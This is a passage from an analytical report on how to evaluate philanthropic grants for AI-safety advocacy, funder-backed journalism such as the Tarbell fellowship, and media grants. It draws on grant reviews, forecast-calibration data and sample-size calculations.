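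Funding rose over the same period. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August alone. This money wasn't for campaigns. Coefficient says rapid progress in AI was one reason for the increase, so grants and political interest can rise together because both respond to the same news.

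The campaign and the incidents may also have depended on each other. Sobel's bill might have attracted little notice without the July attack, but he might have had no bill ready when people began to pay attention if ControlAI hadn't been involved.

If so, an evaluator who looks back from late 2026 will overrate the original grant. Suppose a campaign would produce a benefit worth $5 million after a major incident and nothing otherwise, and the chance of an incident was 40% when the funder decided. The grant's expected value was then $2 million, but after an incident the grant looks as though it was always worth $5 million. A funder who copies the strategy in another country should estimate its value from the chance of an incident there, rather than from the fact that one happened in the first country.

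Comparing countries won't easily separate the effect of ControlAI's work from the effect of the incidents, because every country heard about the same incidents and ControlAI also works in the US, Canada and Germany. US legislators have announced a similar ban, but ControlAI had shared its own draft bill with congressional offices, so its work may have contributed there too.

ControlAI could have learned much more by choosing at random which of the 650 MPs to approach first. If 65 of the first 325 (20%) publicly supported a ban by September, compared with about 33 (10%) of those still waiting, the gap would be far too large to blame on chance. News coverage wouldn't explain it either, since both groups would have seen the same headlines. MPs talk to each other, so the comparison would probably understate the campaign's effect. A group that already plans to contact everyone could do this at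 almost no cost, and a funder could ask for it before the campaign begins.

### Houses and hens

Coefficient Giving's claimed successes in housing and farm animal welfare are easier to assess than anything in AI policy, though the evidence for them also comes largely from Coefficient Giving itself. In its 2025 letter, chief executive Alexander Berger writes that grantees "led the charge" for two reforms that make it easier to build homes, New York City's City of Yes and California's SB 79. He expects the California law to lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes.

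Berger recalls that a few small early grants were enough to make his organisation the movement's biggest funder, so there were few other donors who might have paid instead. That supports the claim that these grants mattered, and it isn't true of recent AI grants. But high rents might eventually have pushed politicians towards reform anyway, and other people worked for the same laws. The phrase "led the charge" leaves open how much sooner the reforms came because of the grants.

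SB 79 allows taller buildings near public transport stops, so researchers will be able to measure the law's effect by comparing the number of homes built just inside the areas it covers with the number built just outside. They would still need process tracing to judge how much of that effect was due to the advocates.

Campaigns against cages for hens provide much better evidence of what the advocates themselves achieved. Each company either agrees to a specific demand or refuses. Coefficient Giving counts more than 2,700 promises, enough for an evaluator to check whether targeted companies agreed sooner than similar companies that weren't targeted. Hundreds of promises that each came a week after a protest could not all be coincidences. New laws and pressure from competitors may also have played a part, and an evaluator also has to check that the companies kept their promises.

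Berger credits Coefficient's farm animal work as a whole with helping more than 3 billion animals so far. People can visit a barn to check whether the cages have gone, even if they disagree about how much better a hen's life is without a cage or how many companies would have changed anyway.

New York's new office will be able to count incident reports and check how many arrived within 72 hours, but it won't be able to tell how many catastrophes those reports prevented, because a year without a catastrophe would look the same whether or not the law had worked.

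## Can funded journalism stay independent of its funders?

A funder can check later whether an advocacy group got the law it asked legislators for, but a funder of journalism can't ask for a particular article. People trust news reports partly because they assume that nobody with a cause to promote chose the conclusions, and most funders of reporting on AI risk do have a cause. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a clear example of the problem because it takes nearly all its money from such funders and places its reporters in mainstream newsrooms.

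### What Tarbell pays for

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022. Its best-known programme is a year-long fellowship. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism, then nine months reporting for a news organisation such as CBS News, *Time* or *MIT Technology Review*. Tarbell pays their salaries, which are $75,000 to $120,000 for most fellows and up to $135,000 for senior ones. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them.

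Tarbell also gives $1,000 to $20,000 for individual pieces of reporting. The grant directory Granted AI lists the main criteria as potential impact, reach to influential audiences, journalistic experience and feasibility. Tarbell tends to choose people who have already published something similar, according to GFMD's *Original reporting on artificial intelligence and its impacts grant*. Journalists don't need an outlet when they apply, but Creative Writing News reports that successful applicants may need a letter of interest from an editor before they get the money.

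In October 2026 Tarbell announced a much larger programme for whole newsrooms and new media ventures. It aims to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). A year earlier, Tarbell had planned only a $500,000 pilot. The first two grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, and $250,000 for a team at the US public broadcaster NPR.

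Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%), Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million (8%), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $150,000 (about 0.6%).

A *firewall* is a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about coverage. Crosson describes two in Abu-Fadel's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026). One separates donors from Tarbell's work, and the other separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it supports. Tarbell also names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Such rules are common in non-profit news. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, denies donors any right to review or influence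 articles.

The second firewall can't protect *Transformer*, a publication about AI that Tarbell runs itself. *Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics* states a few core views, names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and says that funders have no say in coverage. This disclosure is honest, but an evaluator shouldn't count *Transformer*'s articles as evidence of what fellows write for independent editors.

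### The NBC dispute

NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow around September 2025. In October it published the fellow's story about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised the company. One of the non-profits was FLI, a Tarbell donor.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor. NBC then quietly added a note to the story about the connection between Tarbell and FLI.

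While Tani was still asking questions, the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, published a critical article titled *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who also write about safety and regulation often. Several of the subjects it listed, such as cheating and the energy use of data centres, aren't usually the main concerns of donors worried about extinction. The review shows that fellows write many negative stories about AI, but not that Tarbell's money is the reason.

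Tani's own article came out on 7 December. OpenAI declined to comment for it, but people who share the company's view of AI argued that newsrooms were accepting free labour and favouring one ideology. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporter instead of answering the findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said Coefficient was not involved in decisions about coverage.

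Tani wrote that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops and interesting work, but that editors might want to "think twice" about reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view. He also asked an expert on ethics in non-profit media for comment, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

OpenAI had a good argument for disclosure, because readers should have known from the start that one of the story's subjects had helped fund the reporter's employer. But nobody seems to have shown that the story was wrong or that the money changed it, so OpenAI's argument against the story itself was weak.

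A note about FLI also leaves out the more important connections. Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, gave Tarbell far more than FLI did. Tani describes Coefficient Giving, the source of most of the money, as having ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A reader who learned only about FLI's $150,000 might reasonably conclude there was little to worry about. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* (2026) describes a toolkit for cases like these, where a funder's staff, board members or donors have ties to organisations its grantees cover.

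The dispute doesn't seem to have deterred newsrooms. Semafor broke the news of the new fund in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) and again described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement", but NPR took the money anyway.

### What a firewall stops

Money can influence coverage in at least four ways, and a firewall deals fully with only one of them.

| Kind of influence | Example | Does a firewall stop it? |
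|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A donor asks an editor to drop a story | Yes, if everyone respects it |
| Choice of people | Most of the reporters chosen already worry about AI | No |
| Choice of topics | Grants pay for stories about AI companies but not about AI charities | No |
| Self-censorship | A fellow who hopes for another year avoids criticising a donor | Only partly |

**Direct control** does happen elsewhere. Semafor's *Donors could steer coverage at Daily Caller nonprofit* reports on a conservative news organisation whose donors could influence what it covered. Benjamin Leff, a law professor quoted there, thinks journalists' ethics, not non-profit law, protect against this, so a firewall's effectiveness depends on the people who maintain it.

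Tarbell's firewall seems to have held. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the outlet's editors. Roose said that Tarbell hadn't interfered when it worked with Newton's publication, Platformer. All of these people benefit from Tarbell's money, so their accounts are weak evidence on their own. But OpenAI had strong reason to publicise an example of interference, and none has appeared.

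**The choice of people** happens before the firewall matters. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That could be true and still produce a group with unusual views, even if nobody asks applicants for their opinions. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants already worry about an AI catastrophe. They have probably read more about AI than the others, so suppose 20% of them pass a test of AI knowledge, compared with 10% of the rest. Six worried applicants and seven others would pass, raising the worried share from 30% of applicants to 46% of those who pass.

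Where Tarbell advertises also affects who applies. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is aimed at people who want a career in journalism and are thinking deeply about the implications of advanced AI. Tarbell also advertised the fellowship on the job board of the National Association of Hispanic Journalists, which reaches a very different group. Newsrooms are another check because they also interview candidates, but they can choose only from people Tarbell has approved.

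Critics can also point to what the funders hoped to achieve. Open Philanthropy gave $575,000 for the fellowship in its early years, and listed the grant under its work to expand the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. The Tarbell Center, asking for donations on Manifund in 2025, named journalists' scepticism about such risks as one reason newsrooms cover AI badly. A defender can reply that Tarbell wants reporters to know the evidence, as a medical reporter should on vaccines. But experts agree much more about vaccines than about AI catastrophe, so a course on AI risk has to leave more room for disagreement.

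Tarbell **chooses its topics** openly and deliberately. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects for the June 2026 round of reporting grants: AI companies, policy and politics, explainers, government and military uses, effects on work, and developments in China. This is a wide range, and a reporter could investigate AI safety groups under "policy and politics". In 2023, for example, Politico reported that a group closely linked to Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Senate offices. But in its appeal to donors, Tarbell's examples of lobbying worth exposing were both on the opposite side from its funders: the campaign against the California bill SB 1047 and the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future.

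Research on foundations and journalism suggests that indirect influence is more common than interference. In *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright (2019) interviewed journalists and funders in international non-profit news. The foundations didn't try to control what reporters wrote, but their money encouraged longer, "impactful" coverage of particular themes outside the main news agenda and gave journalists more non-reporting tasks. Looking only for censored articles would not reveal these effects.

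**Self-censorship** is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because the stories reporters drop are never published. Chris Arsenault, a journalist turned professor, surveyed Canadian reporters whose jobs depended on government grants. None of them could name a story they had dropped or reframed because of the funding, according to Renton Reporter's *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn’t skew news* (2026). About two thirds worried that the money would *look* like a conflict of interest. Arsenault did find several cases of advertisers interfering with local reporting.

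The newspaper's headline goes further than the evidence supports. Reporters may not notice or admit that they avoid a subject, and nearly all of those surveyed worked for small-town papers, where they probably had few chances to embarrass the national government that funded them. Tarbell fellows, by contrast, cover AI full time and will constantly come across the donors' other projects. Tarbell can also extend a placement for another year, which gives fellows a reason to stay on good terms with it.

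Refusing grants from AI companies' critics doesn't necessarily make a newsroom more independent, because it may take money from the companies themselves. OpenAI has funded local journalism and newsroom AI fellowships, and the Columbia Journalism Review quotes Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, defending his company's paid deal with OpenAI. If a newsroom already takes such money, a grant from the critics might make it less dependent on either side.

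Having many donors helps a newsroom stay independent because it relies less on each one. In Chicago, the local journalism funder Press Forward collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors for reporting on immigration and divided it among 12 news organisations, according to Boston 25 News' *Press Forward completes nearly $600M in journalism investments about 2 years early*. If the donors gave equal amounts, each provided about 8% of the money. They still chose the topic together, so this arrangement reduces the pressure to please any one donor, but the donors as a group still influence what gets covered.

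Tarbell has 11 funders by Manifund's count, but it would struggle to survive without Coefficient Giving, though it could easily lose the other ten. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 raised through Manifund because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The refund shows that Tarbell cares about its reputation, but it was only about 0.1% of the money Tarbell had received.

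### The funder's dilemma

Funders worried about AI want journalism to have consequences. Tarbell told donors that good reporting could hold AI companies to their voluntary safety promises and help policymakers recognise early warnings of danger. So it seems natural to judge a grant by whether its stories led to hearings or laws.

Suppose one reporter exposes a dangerous AI system, and a state passes a law in response. Another discovers that a widely reported AI incident never happened, and the state drops a bill. Both have done valuable work, but a funder that judges grants by the number of new safety laws will renew only the first grant. Other reporters can see who got more money, and this can influence their coverage even if the funder respects the firewall and never calls an editor.

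Readers may also eventually notice that a funder is steering the coverage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an article convinces 20 of every 100 legislative aides who read it if they believe the reporter was independent, but only five if they suspect a campaign group chose the conclusion. Steering would then have to make each convinced aide worth four times as much just to break even. Readers would also come to suspect articles that nobody had steered.

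Tarbell faces this dilemma too, since potential impact is one of its criteria. Investigative reporters also like their work to have an impact, and newspapers boast when an article leads to an official inquiry. The criterion does little harm if any important consequence counts, including the debunking of a false alarm, but it does more if grantees learn that only consequences in one direction count.

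### Judging the work without steering it

A safer measure is one that a reporter can improve only by doing better journalism. None of the obvious candidates is perfect.

**Publication in an established outlet** means that an editor with a reputation to protect accepted the work. Editors sometimes turn fellows down. Semafor had a fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. But a newsroom may accept a free reporter whom it would not pay for, especially when money is short. NBC announced major layoffs about a month after it took on its Tarbell fellow.

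Publication also doesn't show what would have happened without the grant. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and reviews charities, doubted in 2025 that the field needed much more investment, because he could already find plenty of technology reporting. A funder could ask host newsrooms which stories they would otherwise have assigned to someone else.

**Fellows' later careers** are one test of whether newsrooms will pay for their work themselves. Tarbell reported in 2025 that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. It had made only 25 placements by then, so the percentage is probably based on fewer than 25 people, and one or two more hires would change it noticeably. An extra year funded by Tarbell is weaker evidence than a job funded by the newsroom. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* gives an example of the stronger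 evidence, in which the publication took over the salary of Kai Williams, a reporter Tarbell had supported, and told subscribers that they were now paying for his work.

There is no comparison with applicants who nearly won a fellowship. If 42% of them also found good jobs in journalism, the fellowship may have had little effect on fellows' careers.

Accuracy should matter to every funder, whatever its views. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's journalists had read his papers, asked critical questions and made far fewer mistakes than the average reporter he dealt with. He stressed that he didn't mean they agreed with him. His testimony is useful, but he also directed $10,000 to Tarbell. Similar praise from an OpenAI press officer would be more convincing.

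Published corrections are less personal but much rarer. Suppose a newsroom corrects 2% of its articles, while the true rate for fellows is 1%. An evaluator would need about 2,300 articles from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty fellows writing 50 articles a year each would take more than two years to produce that many. Counting corrections can also make an outlet that hides its mistakes look more accurate than one that admits them.

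**Reporting that criticises the funders' friends** is the best evidence against self-censorship. Tani found that some fellows' stories were positive about AI, and that others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The criticism of Anthropic is encouraging because the company has ties to Coefficient Giving, but it isn't a very hard test, since a donor who fears AI may welcome a story about Anthropic being careless. A fellow would show more independence by reporting that Coefficient Giving had wasted millions, or that a famous warning about AI rested on bad evidence. There doesn't seem to be a public count of such articles.

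To check whether fellows stay independent, a funder could pay outside editors with different views on AI to review a random sample of the fellows' articles after the fellowships end. The editors would read these articles mixed with colleagues' articles on the same subjects, with the names removed, and score them all for accuracy and fairness. They could also list important stories about AI funders that other outlets covered and the fellows' newsrooms missed. The funder would see only the combined results, so it couldn't punish individual reporters for embarrassing it. It shouldn't demand a certain number of critical stories, because that would also steer coverage, and reporters would find faults whether or not they existed.

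## What do reviews of past grants show?

AI safety funders seldom publish what became of their past grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out from public information what became of 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The grants came from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

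Sempere searched for each recipient on Google and on two online forums popular with people in the field. He compared what he found with the fund's stated purpose for the grant, and if the plan had changed, he gave credit for something similarly valuable. He worked alone and contacted few recipients, partly because he wanted to see how much he could learn from a low-effort review. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

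| Result | Grants | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

### One table, several success rates

Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40% but did not show how he calculated it. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. The rate depends on how one counts the six grants he could find little about, and on whether larger grants count for more.

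| Assumption about the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All six failed | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| All six succeeded | 74% | 76% |

The first row has the largest gap because the unknown grants were bigger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. Including the five grants that Sempere didn't assess widens the range further, so the success rate by dollars could be anywhere from 33% to 81%.

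Assuming that all six failed is probably too harsh. Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no visible results and found that several recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. But leaving the six out is probably too generous, since people usually publicise successes more than failures. The true figure by number of grants is therefore probably between 48% and 65%.

Even an exact success rate would be of limited use to a funder looking for hits. A grant that slightly exceeded a modest goal and one that transformed the field would both count as "more successful than expected", so the table would look the same even if one of the 23 grants had done 99% of the good.

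Sempere also noticed that recipients who had already done similar work did significantly better than the others. This supports funders' habit of relying on track records. But people with a public record are also easier to look up, so he was more likely to find their successes.

Most of the 23 grants were unrelated to media, and Sempere published his assessments of only two. One was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He rated the grant as successful as expected, mainly because Kocherga's organiser told him that it had kept the centre open until 2020, when the centre began to support itself. The other was the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles.

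### Ten cents a view

Sempere rated the Miles grant more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated that each view cost 7 cents, assuming one grant a year.

Nine videos with 107,000 views each come to 963,000 views. The 2019 grant alone works out to 4 cents per view, but the fund gave Miles another $60,000 in 2020, which raises the total to $99,000 and the cost to 10.3 cents per view. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from fans on Patreon, a crowdfunding site, and counting two years of that raises the cost to 12.8 cents. If some of the 2020 money paid for videos that came out after the review, the 10.3 and 12.8 cent figures are too high.

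Sempere thought that even 30 cents per view would be cheap. Miles's videos cost 10.3 cents per view, more than three times the 3 cents for a promoted YouTube view, but a promoted view lasts about 15 seconds. His videos would cost less per second watched if viewers watched for more than about 51 seconds on average.

The rating is fair as a judgement of audience size, but Sempere wrote that the deciding factor was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and he had no data on that. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), the fund's departing chair later named Miles among the grantees behind its "great" grants, also without evidence about what his viewers went on to do.

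### The failures stay private

Sempere wrote a verdict on each grant he assessed but kept most private. He worried that a bad review would distress recipients or damage their reputations, when most had probably just taken a sensible risk that failed. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could hurt someone unfairly. He shared the verdicts with some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful.

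These are good reasons, but as a result the public has two favourable examples and cannot check any of the six disappointing verdicts. A funder could avoid much of the problem by asking applicants to agree in advance to a short public note on the result. Applicants could then decide whether the money is worth the risk of embarrassment.

The LTFF moved in the opposite direction. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, while its managers still worked part-time. abergal stopped requiring detailed public explanations, and said the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She also let some recipients keep their grants private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, private grants made up 11% of the money.

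Her defence was that making more good grants mattered more than explaining them, and that privacy gave the fund access to better opportunities. She may have been right, but anyone who repeated Sempere's exercise on those later grants would have much less to compare the results with.

### When a search finds nothing

If a reviewer can't find a film or game that a grant funded, it probably doesn't exist, because such work has to reach an audience. A failed search is weaker evidence against research, which may only ever be read by a few colleagues. Suppose half of all grants lead to finished work, and a search would find 95% of finished films but only 50% of finished research. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the work exists is about 5% for a film and 33% for research.

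In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to a small studio, Lone Pine Games, for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no mention of the game outside the fund's own records. The manager who assessed the proposal agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but noted that the studio might still publish something.

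The effect of even a popular game can be hard to judge. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. Two participants in one discussion judged its effect by what their acquaintances happened to mention. One, an LTFF manager, knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety research because of it, and became more sceptical of games as a result. The other knew several people who had discovered AI safety through the game, and guessed that this was worth more than $100,000.

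The fund asked recipients for a progress report every six months, so it had much of the information that Sempere lacked. Spending 2% of the $9.1 million it gave out in the year to March 2023 would have provided $182,000 for reviews, or about $690 per grant, enough to pay someone to read the reports and call the recipients who seemed to have disappeared.

### Can funders predict their own results?

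Funders can also learn from their own forecasts if they write them down before they know the result. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had staff do this for years, and Prieto (2022) checked their accuracy in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts about grants in every area the organisation funded. Of the 1,345 that were ready to check, they had marked 743 as true or false.

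A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster expects. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should happen. The table groups the 743 forecasts by how likely staff thought each event was.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
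| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they felt almost certain. Of the eight events they considered more than 90% likely, only five happened. Eight is a small number, but if each event had a 95% chance, three or more would fail to happen less than 1% of the time. Prieto advised staff to lower forecasts that felt almost certain.

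The lowest-probability forecasts matter more for long shots. Staff gave these events a 6% chance on average, and 11% of them happened. With only 44 forecasts, that gap could easily be luck.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Somebody who gives every event a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but a funder couldn't use those forecasts to choose between two grants. The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

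Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²] ÷ n

Suppose an investigator predicts that each of ten channels has an 80% chance of reaching 100,000 subscribers, and eight of them do. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and saying 50% every time always scores 0.25.

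Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217, only modestly better than 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who called every event either 68% or 32% likely would score about the same. Open Philanthropy's staff were roughly calibrated, but they weren't very good at telling which milestones a grantee would reach. Prieto noted that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might have improved the score.

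The true score may also be worse than 0.217, because forecasters usually marked their own forecasts and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. The 487 overdue forecasts that nobody had marked might have had different results from the others.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar check of 198 forecasts. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about how quickly work would get done.

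Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make forecasts, but as of October 2026 it doesn't seem to have published another check of their accuracy. It has been winding down its separate Forecasting Fund, according to a February 2026 notice in its *Request for Proposals*. That fund promoted forecasting elsewhere, so winding it down doesn't mean staff have stopped forecasting their own grants.

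### A correct forecast can describe a useless grant

An investigator might correctly predict that a documentary will be finished by March, appear at two festivals and reach a million viewers, even if all of that could have happened without the grant or the film changed nobody's view of AI. In an internal document that Prieto quotes, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the organisation might never learn whether its grant caused a grantee's success, but he hoped that checking forecasts would at least hold it accountable for something.

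Some of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about its own opinions. In one, it gave an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. In another, it gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good". A funder that likes all its grantees and renews every grant could score well on such questions, whatever the grants achieved.

Investigators could make their forecasts more informative by predicting what would happen *without* the grant. Nobody can check that for a film the funder supports, but the funder can check it for films it turns down. If investigators expect only 20% of rejected films to get made, but 70% find money elsewhere, they are probably overestimating how much difference their grants make. Rejected films will differ from accepted ones, so the comparison works best for proposals that were narrowly rejected.

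### Outside reviews of the funds

Donors who give through a fund also need to evaluate the fund itself. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reviewed two funds that work on AI and other catastrophic risks, the LTFF and one run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split its own risk-reduction budget equally between them.

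The reviewers thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process, but recorded its reasoning poorly and often replied to applicants too slowly. They recommended the fund partly because they knew of no clearly better alternative. Their recommendation is useful to a donor who has already decided to fund such work, but it doesn't show that the fund's grants did much good.

Each review took about ten working days, including planning and discussion. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, acknowledges that Longview let the reviewers read its full reasoning for only some grants, and hid sensitive details even in those. Townsend also disclosed that Giving What We Can had started the fund it was now reviewing and had written the fund's public reports. Giving What We Can, Longview and the LTFF also belonged to the same legal entity.

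Townsend mostly examined how Longview made decisions, and was impressed by how it consulted experts and considered the case against each grant. For one older grant, he could compare Longview's forecasts with public information, and the grantee had done as well as predicted or better. Longview itself checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant, so it left out the grantees it dropped, which had probably done worse relative to its forecasts.

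Townsend couldn't say whether an extra dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the LTFF. He explained that experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad at all, and that the field has no widely accepted measure of success.

Reviews of funds also go out of date quickly. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the 2023 verdict on the LTFF doesn't apply to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has different managers. Giving What We Can expects to review the new fund once it has a track record, most likely in early 2027. In 2021, readers of Sempere's review pointed out that the LTFF had already changed a great deal since it made the grants he reviewed.

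### Telling 5% from 10%

Even if reviewers could see everything, most funders make too few media and advocacy grants to measure their hit rate. Suppose a funder wants to know whether 10% of its grants are hits, or only 5%. By the usual standards, it should run no more than a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the true rate is 5%, and have an 80% chance of noticing if the true rate is 10%. The number of grants it needs is

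[1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 185

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. To compare two funders, one with each hit rate, an evaluator would need about 435 grants from each.

A funder would learn very little about its hit rate from 23 grants, the number in Sempere's review. Two hits would be only 1.3 times as likely with a 10% hit rate as with a 5% one. No hits would be 3.5 times as likely with the lower rate, which is better evidence but far from proof.

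The LTFF made more than 185 grants in a single year, but they ranged from mathematics to career changes. If a tenth of each year's grants had been for media, the fund would have needed about ten years to make 185 media grants. By then the managers, the audience and AI would have changed, so the early grants might be a poor guide to the next one.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers always identify hits correctly. Suppose they spot 80% of real hits and mistake 5% of the other grants for hits. A true rate of 10% would look like 12.5%, and a true rate of 5% would look like 8.75%. The gap is smaller, so the funder would need about 490 grants instead of 185 to tell the two rates apart.

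One way to get more data is to study older foundations. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, estimating the value of their greatest successes and dividing it by their total spending. He eventually offered $2,000 for the work but abandoned the plan in August 2017. Most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest had few from before 2000.

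A funder can learn more from a small number of grants by measuring how well each one did than by labelling it a hit or a miss. Twenty videos are too few to establish a 5% hit rate, but enough to show that the funder regularly expects twice as many viewers as it gets. The funder can correct that mistake within a year or two.

### Good decisions that fail

A funder can make a good grant that fails or a foolish one that succeeds, just as someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still made a bad decision. When results depend so much on luck, it makes sense to judge the decision to fund by what the funder knew at the time.

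This can excuse almost any result, because a fund's supporters can treat failures as proof of courage and successes as proof of skill. Sempere was disappointed by the 30 to 40% success rate he found, but thought it might mean the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought instead that so many successes showed the fund was too cautious.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, admits that a strategy is harder to learn from when failure is common. A funder can't tell from a film's failure alone whether the grant was a reasonable bet or a hopeless one.

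The fund manager behind the $100,000 game grant defended it by pointing out that most early software projects produce nothing, and that in 2022 money was plentiful and good proposals were scarce. This is a reasonable defence of taking a risk on a game, but a much weaker one of how the fund structured the grant. The fund did not tie payments to progress, although stopping after an unconvincing prototype could have saved much of the money. A reviewer could have made that criticism on the day of the grant, before the outcome was known.

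To judge decisions fairly, reviewers need the reasons the funder wrote down at the time, because people tend to remember having had more doubts about a failure than they did. The reviewers should also not know the results. A funder could give them 20 old proposals, half of which it had rejected, and ask which they would support and what they would want to check first. If they kept questioning the same kind of assumption in the approved grants, the funder would have found a weakness in its judgement without waiting for hundreds of results.

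Results still matter in the long run. If a funder makes 200 grants that each have an independent 5% chance of being a hit, the chance that none is a hit is about 1 in 28,000. A funder with no hits after 200 such grants should therefore conclude that its estimates were wrong.

### Paying for success afterwards

Some people would rather pay for projects after they succeed than make these predictions. In one version, an investor pays for a video at the start and receives an *impact certificate*, which represents credit for whatever good the video does. If a funder later decides that the video was valuable, it buys the certificate. The investor loses money on failures, so they have a reason to look for talented creators whom funders have overlooked.

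A finished video is easier to judge than a proposal because the funder can watch it and see who else watched it. The funder still has to decide how much good the video did, and paying simply by the number of views will encourage people to make sensational videos.

A more serious problem is that, as in venture capital, investors can lose only what they put in. Suppose a $100,000 campaign has a 50% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 50% chance of doing $2 million worth of harm by turning a political party against AI regulation. On average it does $500,000 worth of harm, so nobody should fund it. But if a funder is expected to pay $400,000 for a success and nothing for a failure, the investor would receive $200,000 on average, twice the original stake.

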